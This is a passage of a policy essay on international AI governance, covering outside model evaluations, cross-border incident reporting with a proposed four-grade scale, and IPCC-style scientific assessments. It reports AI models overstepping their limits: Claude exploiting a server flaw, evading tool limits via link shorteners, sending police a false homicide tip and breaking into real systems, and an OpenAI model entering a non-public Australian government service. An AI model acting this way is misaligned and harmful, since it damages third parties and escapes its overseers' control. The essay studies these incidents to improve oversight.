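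Private evaluators can get deeper access, sometimes with restrictions on what they publish. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the nonprofit METR (2026) received the final model, a version without guardrails and the model's unedited reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. That matters because METR's measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain runs, and readers need to see that judgement in full. Evaluators can also examine a company's argument instead of its model, as METR (2026) did when it used unpublished material to review part of a risk report from Anthropic.

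OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to check the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company. An embedded evaluator can see more than one who only sends questions to a model. How useful the findings are to other countries depends on whether the evaluator can publish them without the company's approval.

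An international body without legal powers could test open models, and it could pay for ordinary customer access to closed ones, with the safeguards on. Its members could share their own test results if their agreements with developers allowed it. The body could also ask developers for more access, and they might agree if one joint test replaced several national ones. But it could not require access to a model that a company uses only in-house, which may be the most capable one.

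### Running tests, accrediting testers or writing protocols

If the body ran its own tests, the many countries that cannot assess frontier models themselves would get results that did not come from a rival government or a developer. But the body would need specialists, computing power and secure premises, and it would compete with the national institutes for staff. To test closed models, it would also need the developers' permission, which it could not compel.

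Accrediting other testers would take fewer staff. The body could give every applicant the same open model and check whether the applicant reproduced a known score. But there is hardly any standard yet to accredit them against. NAAIMES's guidance covers automatically graded tests of models, but not tests of agents or safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. An accredited tester might therefore not be competent at the tests governments most need. There would also be few applicants, because the institutions for independent assessment are "embryonic", according to the UN AI Panel.

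Writing protocols is the cheapest option and the easiest for rivals to accept. Lawmakers also need them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act, California's law and developers' promises at a summit in Seoul all call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. The EU's code of practice asks for "state of the art" methods without defining them. If such laws referred to an international protocol, developers would have to follow it, much as parties to the Paris Agreement must follow the IPCC's inventory guidelines. Protocols alone would not make results comparable, however, since Singapore and South Korea got different scores from a shared plan.

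The body should therefore start by writing protocols and organising regular joint tests of open models, which national institutes would carry out. No developer could block these tests, and Chinese institutes could take part without joining the existing network. Accreditation could follow once several institutes can reproduce each other's scores for AI agents. The body would have little reason to build its own laboratory until governments gave it the right to test closed models.

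## Sharing incidents and warnings across borders

Tests miss some faults, which come to light only when an AI system does something it should not. An international body could tell other developers and governments what happened so that they could guard against it. It would need to cover both incidents, in which an AI system caused harm, and near misses, in which it could have but did not.

People often propose sharing warnings as an early function for an international AI body because a warning is useful as soon as it arrives. A hospital that learns how an AI agent got into another hospital's records can fix the same weakness that week, even if no government has agreed to limit AI. Airlines and nuclear operators have shared warnings for decades, though for different reasons.

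### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, began receiving the reports. Its staff remove names, look for hazards and alert whoever can fix them. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.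 NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

An annex to the 1944 treaty on civil aviation sets compulsory international rules for aircraft accidents. The country where an aircraft crashes must quickly notify the countries where it was registered, designed and built, and where the airline is based. Investigators look for causes to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and they aim to publish a final report within a year. The rules also cover serious incidents, in which an accident very nearly happened. For AI, the countries to notify might be those where the harm occurred, where the developer is based, and where the data centre running the model is located.

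### Why states report nuclear accidents

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Under the convention, if a release of radioactive material could affect safety in another country, the state responsible must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then add details such as the likely cause, the weather and radiation readings.

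Since 1990 officials have also graded nuclear events on a scale from 1 to 7, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. The IAEA asks countries to report events at level 2 or above within 24 hours. Officials can grade near misses on the same scale as accidents, even if no radiation escaped, provided that enough of the plant's layers of protection failed.

States report nuclear accidents partly because neighbours can measure fallout and would probably detect an unreported accident. But the convention sets no penalty for failing to report, and it lets each state judge whether a release matters to other states. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data to the international network that detects nuclear tests.

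Most AI incidents leave nothing that a neighbouring country could measure. A scheme for AI would therefore depend more on the aviation method, in which people report because they are protected and a neutral organisation receives the reports.

### Reporting to the OECD and the EU

The OECD has done the most work on definitions. It calls an event that leads to harm an AI incident, and one that could plausibly lead to harm an AI hazard, a category that includes near misses. In 2025 it published a common reporting framework. No government or company has to use it, but anyone who does must complete seven of its 29 items.

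*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang, 2026) cites Stanford University's count of 362 AI incidents in 2025 and a British institute's count of 1,664 cases of AI systems out of control by August 2026. These organisations count differently from the OECD, so their figures cannot be combined with its tally of news stories to get a trend.

The EU has a legal duty to report. Under the AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must tell the European Commission's AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report:

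| Type of serious incident | Deadline after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines are a good starting point for an international scheme, but the duty mainly covers harm that has already happened. A developer need not report a single near miss, and the AI Office is not required to warn countries outside the EU. California also requires developers to report certain grave incidents, normally within 15 days.

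### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents and established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence". Neither statement defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would give.

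A near miss may have encouraged the agreement. Wang, citing CNN, says that in the spring an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst realised the report was baseless. CNN published the story on 18 September, and American and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York two days later. Neither government has connected the two events, and Wang infers a link only from their dates.

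The channel might not have helped in that case. To use it, American officials would have had to tell China that their forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship by mistake, and an agreement that does not define an incident does not oblige them to do so.

The US-China AI incident channel does not appear to be running. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, still described it as a plan on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert.

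Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the two countries' AI dialogue as scheduled for that month, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place.

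Chinese commentators have made fairly specific proposals for the channel. Wallstreetcn carried one article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. It calls for China and the United States to define a major risk first, and to agree on which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. American analysts have pointed out the same gaps, so the governments could probably work on them without settling their larger disputes.

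A channel also needs regular use. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, although the two militaries had a telephone link. By contrast, operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow exchange test messages every hour. Officials could use the AI channel each month to discuss minor faults, so that they would know each other before an emergency.

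Even a working channel would serve only two countries. If an American model caused trouble in Kenya or Brazil, that country's government would have no right to a warning.

### One false tip, step by step

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took actions on real websites that they should not have. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a payment or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

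In one case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July 2026 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms.

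The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published its findings two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

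Existing arrangements would not have revealed the tip any sooner. It probably did not meet the EU's definition of a serious incident or California's narrower one, and the OECD's monitor could not have found it before the news coverage in October.

The definition of a reportable event has to include tests and internal use, because this model was not working for a customer. It also has to distinguish harm from near misses, where luck prevented the harm. This event was a near miss because the spam filter stopped the tip, but Anthropic had not put the filter there for that purpose, and a detective who read the tip might have wasted days on it.

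**Grade it.** A scale for AI could have four grades, with near misses graded partly by what they could have caused:

| Grade | What qualifies | Example | Developer's first report | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | Unintended action with little potential for harm | Claude's use of link shorteners | Quarterly list | National authority; the body receives totals |
| 2. Limited | Minor harm, or a near miss that could have seriously affected a person or organisation | The false tip | Within 3 days | Affected party and national authority; the body receives an anonymous account within 14 days |
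| 3. Serious | Serious harm, or a break-in to someone else's systems | The breach at Hugging Face | Within 24 hours | Affected parties, national authority, the body, and governments of countries with affected systems |
| 4. Emergency | Severe harm that is under way and could cross borders | An AI agent spreading through power companies' networks | At once, by telephone | All member governments |

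The developer would propose a grade and the national authority could change it. If the facts were unclear, the developer would choose the higher grade and could lower it later without penalty.

The 24-hour limit comes from the nuclear scale, and the three-day limit comes from the EU's rule for reporting aviation safety events. Both would start when the developer had good reason to suspect an event, since a full investigation could take months.

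These deadlines alone would hardly have changed the Philadelphia case. Of the 81 days between the tip and the notice to police, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. The procedure therefore also needs to require developers to look for incidents. Most web forms send their contents in a distinct type of request that software can flag, so developers could check for such requests within a week of any test on the live internet.

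| Step | What happened | With the reporting deadlines | With a weekly check as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sends the tip | 18 July | 18 July | 18 July |
| Anthropic finds it | 28 September | 28 September | By 25 July |
| Police learn of it | 7 October | By 1 October | By 28 July |
| Other developers and governments learn of it | 9 October | By 12 October | By 8 August |

With the deadlines alone, other developers might have learned of the case slightly later than they did, because Anthropic published soon after telling the police. Nearly all the improvement comes from the weekly check. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations in October, and with a warning in July it could have done so more than two months earlier.

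At grade 2, the first report would go to the police, because they could remove the tip from their records. Anthropic notified the agencies involved and briefed the White House, but no US federal office has a legal duty to receive such reports and pass them on, so the government would have to appoint one.

Unlike the false tip, other cases have crossed borders. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Under the scheme, this would be a grade 3 event, and OpenAI would have to tell the Australian agency and its own national authority within 24 hours of suspecting it. The international body would then confirm that Australia's AI authority had received the warning.

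People who report incidents should be protected. An engineer who discovers an incident should be able to tell the national authority if managers delay. A company that reports on time could receive the same kind of protection as pilots, so regulators could not use its report as grounds for a fine. It would lose that protection if it hid the incident or missed the deadline, and anyone the model had harmed could still sue.

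Investigators would need the model's instructions, the transcript and the logs to find out why the instructions allowed the model to send forms, why no monitor detected it, and whether other runs had sent anything similar.

Claude's earlier break-ins show why outsiders should take part. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while gathering records for METR, the outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in, from January.

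The body could send developers a short notice that a ban on "destructive" submissions does not stop a model from sending false information, and that tests on live websites should block form submissions by default. The notice would not need to name Anthropic or the police. A company running a similar test in August could have changed its settings the day it received the notice.

### Where reporting could fail

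Under-reporting is the most likely failure. A company may not look for incidents, or may give them a low grade. Protection for reporters helps, and so does a second source. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year and the affected organisations separately report 30, of which 12 appear on both lists. If the two lists are independent, the body can estimate the total:

total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

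The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. The method also works poorly for events that nobody notices. For ten weeks neither Anthropic nor the police could have reported the false tip, so the duty to look for incidents matters more than the reporting form.

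If developers do look, they may produce far more reports than anyone can read. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity. If every developer forwarded everything its first scan flagged, the body would be overwhelmed.

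For that reason the body would receive only totals for grade 1. But a company could then hide a serious event among thousands of minor ones, so the national authority should check a random sample. Suppose a company lists 10,000 minor events and has given 200 of them too low a grade. An inspector who reads 150 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

This check would almost certainly miss a single hidden event. The sample deters routine downgrading, but an employee or a victim is more likely than the sample to expose one deliberate lie.

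Publishing an incident can also help attackers. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its report, partly at their request, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Software companies have a well-tested practice for limiting this risk, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it and waits, often 90 days, before publishing the details. An AI body could do the same by sending the technical details to the affected parties and a general warning to everyone else. It should avoid storing the details itself, since a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract thieves and spies. However, other developers may not learn enough from the general warning to recognise the same fault in their own systems.

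Governments may withhold a warning to protect a leading company's reputation or to keep a flaw in a rival's systems for their own spies to use. A rule that lets developers and victims report to the body at the same time as to their government would allow the body to pass on the warning even if the government preferred silence. However, some governments would forbid their companies to report abroad, and a voluntary scheme could not overrule them.

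Self-interest should make governments more willing to report emergencies. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria for alerts, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. If an AI agent escaped from an American test and began disrupting Chinese power stations, American officials would have a strong reason to tell China before it retaliated. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe them, which would be easier if earlier warnings about smaller faults had proved accurate.

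## Writing a scientific assessment that governments will use

National returns, test results and incident reports would give governments a lot of evidence about AI, some of it conflicting. Governments are unlikely to use a scientific assessment of this evidence if they distrust the people who wrote it or if it is out of date by the time they read it. The IPCC has worked on the problem of trust for more than three decades, but for AI, outdated assessments are at least as serious a problem.

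### How the IPCC writes a report

Governments decide whether to have a report and when it should appear, then send officials to a scoping meeting, which drafts an outline for governments to approve. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck, who observed the IPCC's plenary sessions from 2014 to 2022, finds that governments come to see a report as their own throughout this process, well before the final vote. A minister whose officials helped choose a report's questions cannot easily dismiss its answers as irrelevant. But governments can also use the outline to keep subjects out, and some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel".

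Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the IPCC's bureau, whose members governments elect, chooses among them. Lead authors write the chapters, and contributing authors supply text, graphs and data. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), review editors check that the authors properly consider every substantial comment and that the text includes genuine controversies. Choosing authors from many regions gives many countries a scientist who can explain the report at home. But the authors are volunteers, which favours people whose employers can spare them.

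The authors write two full drafts before the final one. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Governments then comment once more on the summary. The authors reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC later publishes the replies (IPCC, 2024), so a critic who thinks the authors ignored a study can look up their reason. The fifth assessment took six years and drew more than 140,000 comments from about 2,000 reviewers, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC*. That is roughly 170 comments for each of the 830 lead authors and review editors. If an AI assessment followed the same schedule, comments on the first draft would often concern models that hardly anyone still used by the time of the second.

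Authors also grade their findings by confidence and likelihood. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Likelihood is a probability, where "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. In 2021, the IPCC judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by 2.5 to 4°C (likely) or by 2 to 5°C (very likely). An engineer designing a sea wall would probably plan for the wider range. The grades help only readers who know the scale, because "likely" in ordinary speech can mean almost anything above even odds.

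Finally, governments meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line, but they accept the much longer chapters without negotiating the wording. The authors attend and can object to any sentence that the chapters do not support. The IPCC (2024) describes this as a dialogue between the report's users and its writers. Governments find it awkward to dispute a sentence they have approved. *Politics of Approval* traces sentences and figures from the summaries into ministers' speeches, news coverage and UN reports. This reuse is also why delegates fight over them.

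### Whether consensus understates the risk

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues note in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024) that critics have accused the IPCC of being too optimistic about the effects of warming for the sake of political compromise. The Competitive Enterprise Institute makes the opposite complaint, but a consensus rule could plausibly weaken a warning.

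Suppose 40 experts estimate the chance that an AI-assisted attack will cut off a large city's electricity within five years. Thirty put it at 10% or more, and ten put it at about 1%. The strongest warning all 40 could sign is "at least 1%", which is true but hides the opinion of three-quarters of the group. A sentence that gave both estimates, with the number of experts behind each, would be much more useful to a minister.

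The consensus rule would also weaken a reassuring finding. If the ministers had asked for an upper limit, the 40 experts could have agreed only on the most pessimistic figure any of them held. So consensus mainly makes findings vaguer. In the IPCC's case, the vaguer wording probably does tend towards understatement, because governments that depend on selling oil have a strong interest in softening it and each of them can delay approval of a line. Readers can correct for some of this by reading the chapters, which delegates do not edit, but few ministers will.

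An AI assessment would face similar pressure from different governments. A country with leading developers might want softer language on the risks of frontier models, and a country hoping to attract data centres might want softer language on their electricity and water use.

### The timetable dispute

The IPCC cannot agree on when to publish its next assessment. Under the Paris Agreement, governments periodically take stock of their collective progress, and the second global stocktake is due to end at the climate conference in late 2028. Some governments want all three parts of the assessment to be ready by then. Others want the parts on climate impacts and on cutting emissions to come afterwards, with India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

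Supporters of a later date argue that the faster schedule would leave the authors less than three years, since the IPCC selected them only in August 2025. They also object to fitting the science to a political calendar. In *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026), Bomzan lists the four timetables that delegates were considering in October. Under the fastest, the IPCC would publish the three parts in May, July and September 2028. But the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even then only the first part, on physical science, would arrive before the experts finished their discussions. The other two would still be in time for the ministers.

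Both sides say they want to include developing countries, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) recorded at an earlier meeting. Both claims may be true, because an official from a small island state may need the findings before 2028, while a small delegation elsewhere may be unable to review three huge drafts within a few months of each other.

October's meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable, and it left the IPCC short of money for the following year. Governments resumed the session online in December and agreed on a 2027 budget, but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had said in April that the reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments decided by the end of 2026, a deadline they have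 now missed. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science working group, said that the work could continue, "but under very difficult conditions".

The dispute shows the risk of letting governments set the schedule for an AI assessment. The date of a report can matter as much as its wording, and a government that expects an unwelcome finding can delay the report without disputing the science.

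### Two AI reports that governments do not approve

Neither of the two international assessments of AI needs governments to approve its text.

| | IPCC | UN AI Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate science, impacts and responses | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | General-purpose AI, mainly its risks |
| Part played by governments | Set the outline, nominate authors, comment on drafts, approve the summary | Appoint the 40 members | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
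| Who settles the wording | Governments, for the summary; authors, for the chapters | The members | The chair |
| Treatment of disagreement | Grades of confidence | No member has to endorse every point | Advisers can record a dissent |
| Normal interval | Five to eight years | One year, with briefs in between | One year, with updates in between |

The British government set the procedure for the International AI Safety Report and gave the chair, Yoshua Bengio, full editorial control. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN each had a representative on an advisory panel. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, and a full one in early 2025. Two short updates followed that autumn, before the 2026 edition.

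A chair with the last word can settle arguments quickly, but readers then have to trust the chair. Letting advisers dissent in public reduces that problem a little. Ireland's adviser, for instance, thought the tone of the interim version "excessively negative". Pouget and colleagues list other limits: the report covered risks much more than benefits, the countries involved were mostly rich, and the writers could use only published sources, which excluded developers' confidential data.

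The UN AI Panel has no single editor. The General Assembly's resolution left the 40 members to set most of their own rules, including how to draft and how to reach agreement. They met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report 120 days later.

### The UN AI Panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its text as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that nobody is expected to endorse every point. Under that rule one member cannot block a finding, which makes a report possible in four months. But readers cannot tell how many members doubted a particular finding.

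Much of the report is about how quickly AI is improving and how few organisations control it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of all these models. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

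The members are more cautious about what AI does to people's lives. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, employment fell by about 15% relative to other workers, whereas Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease, and it saved patients' sight because clinics were already there to treat them. The panel also finds "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence of cases where they have not.

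The list of evidence gaps is one of the most useful parts. The panel cannot yet say whether time saved on individual tasks will raise the productivity of whole economies, or what will happen to employment. It does not know how much AI helps someone who wants to cause a pandemic, or under what conditions. It found dozens of governance measures but very little evidence on whether they work. There is no standard way to measure AI's use of energy and water over its whole life cycle. National returns could help fill that last gap, but the others require research.

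The panel's first report is quick, broad and mostly careful, but it shows some signs of haste. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". The panel's mandate rules out policy prescriptions, but the report comes close to making one when it suggests that a global AI fund proposed by the UN Secretary-General "may help". The panel cites the International AI Safety Report for some important claims, including that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and that report's chair also co-chairs the panel. Governments should therefore not count agreement between the two reports as two independent opinions.

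The executive summary gives no confidence grades for its findings, so a busy official sees weak and strong findings presented in the same way. Adding grades would be simple and would make the report more useful. The American and Danish studies, for example, are good but few, come from rich countries and point in different directions. They would count as limited evidence with low agreement, so a claim that AI is already destroying young people's jobs would get low confidence. The figures on who makes notable models would get a much higher grade.

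### What critics say about the panel

Tony Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published three weeks before the report came out, he argues that too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, while too little makes its findings irrelevant to policymakers. In the negotiations, developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel, but richer countries firmly opposed any such channel.

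Nearly everyone agreed on keeping the technology companies at a distance, yet four of the UN AI Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Oweke also points out that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member governments decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval, but the UN AI Panel has no plenary.

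Four members out of 40 cannot win a vote on their own, and they know things about frontier models that a university researcher may not. The vague rules are a more serious weakness, because they leave members to decide among themselves when a colleague should stay out of a discussion. A published rule barring members from drafting or editing passages about their employer's products or competitors would address much of the concern, and the panel could adopt it without going back to the General Assembly.

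In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to the report's definition of AI, which says that AI systems "perceive, learn and act" but does not mention that people design them. Salvaggio compares it with earlier definitions. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and described AI systems as "designed", but the OECD dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU put "designed" back in its AI Act, and the panel left it out again. Governments borrow such definitions when they write laws, so leaving developers out could make it harder to hold them responsible.

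The article's title overstates the case. Elsewhere the panel writes that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and Salvaggio quotes a passage that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. Salvaggio also traces the wording to Bengio's concern with AI that acts in unexpected ways, but offers little evidence that one co-chair's views explain a text that 40 people agreed on. The complaint about the definition is fair, and a few words would fix the definition. Under the IPCC's procedure, a reviewer could have raised the point on a draft, and the authors would have had to answer in writing. Salvaggio could raise it only after publication, and the panel does not have to reply.

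### Proposals for mixed designs

A year before the General Assembly created the panel, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single report could be fast, rigorous, broad and supported by every government, so they proposed two. The UN would run one, modelled on the IPCC's assessments. Governments would help write it over several years, and it would cover the benefits of AI as well as the risks. Independent scientists would write the other every year, on the risks of advanced AI. The OECD, the network of national institutes or the International Science Council could host this annual report. The UN would formally request it as an input to its own work, but each report could be published without waiting for the other.

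Governments carried out half of this plan. The independent annual report continues, but the UN has set up a second one instead of the slow report. Pouget and colleagues had warned against that choice because they thought a scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from governments taking part. They compared it to the UN's committee on the effects of radiation, whose scientists report to the General Assembly without needing governments to approve the text. That arrangement works for radiation partly because the science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

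An Oxford group's *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) tries to combine speed and political support in one organisation. It recommends a council of 40 elected member states above a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Four working groups would cover capabilities and risks, impacts, access, and development goals. Each could include up to three people with industry ties, so the panel's four technology employees could have contributed to these groups without sitting on the main committee.

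The experts would write the annual report, and their text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. A government that disagreed could add a footnote saying so. If the council could not reach consensus on the whole report, approval would take a two-thirds vote. If all 40 members voted, 27 could change a sentence and 14 could stop publication, but no single government could do either.

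This would prevent the kind of deadlock that troubles the IPCC, but it is weaker than the IPCC's procedure in one respect. IPCC authors can resist wording that their chapters do not support, whereas 27 governments on the Oxford council could overrule the experts on a question of fact. Printing the experts' original sentence beside any amendment would discourage this, since a government would have to explain the difference to journalists.

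The UN AI Panel could get some of the same benefit without a council. It could give governments and outside experts six weeks to comment on each annual draft, publish a reply to every comment, and keep final control of the text. Officials who had read a draft and received an answer would have more reason to use the final version. They would feel less ownership of it than of an IPCC summary, but they would also be unable to hold up its publication. The review itself would still add six weeks, which is a significant delay for a report on AI.

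### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

METR measures AI progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In its July report, the UN AI Panel cited research showing that this length doubles every four to seven months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave a similar range, with a doubling time of seven months over the long run and possibly four in 2024. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

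The change over any period follows from the doubling time:

growth factor = 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time in months)

If the task length doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles about 3.3 times in one year (12 ÷ 3.6), which is a tenfold increase, and 20 times in six years.

| Time between reports | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
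| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times | 10 times |
| 3 years, as for biodiversity | 35 times | 512 times | 1,024 times |
| 6 years, as for the IPCC | about 1,250 times | about 262,000 times | about 1,050,000 times |

METR's longest measured task length for a public model is about 27 hours. Multiplying that by 1,050,000 gives about 14,000 years of full-time work, and nobody could time a person on such a task. This calculation is not a forecast, because either the trend would change or the measure would become meaningless long before then.

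There are also reasons to be careful with the shorter periods. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the figures for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Test tasks are also tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the task length OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times the length Google saw in its own.

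The rate of doubling seems more reliable than the task lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the same margin applies to the 3.6-month figure, task lengths would grow by a factor of about 8 to 13 in a year. The analyst could not test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could bias the result.

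Even with these doubts, a six-year cycle is too slow. At the slowest rate in the table, the tasks in the final report would be more than a thousand times as long as those its authors had in mind at the start. An annual report would work better but would still go out of date quickly. Suppose its authors stop collecting evidence two months before publication and officials use it until the next edition a year later. At the fastest rate, the models available on the last day could handle tasks 15 times as long as those in the evidence. The six weeks for comments would make those tasks about 30% longer still.

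The UN AI Panel's own figure shows how this could mislead someone. An official who planned around the July report's seven-month doubling time would expect task lengths to triple in a year, whereas METR's November figure implies a tenfold increase.

### Briefs, updates and triggers

A short brief is the quickest remedy, because a few members can write one in weeks. The panel's first brief was on the Hugging Face breach, and the panel plans others on subjects such as child safety and the environment. But as Oweke notes, briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, and officials may not realise this when both carry the UN's name. The panel could state on the first page who reviewed a brief and for how long. Briefs also follow the news, so a slow change, such as a steady fall in the cost of running capable models, might never get one.

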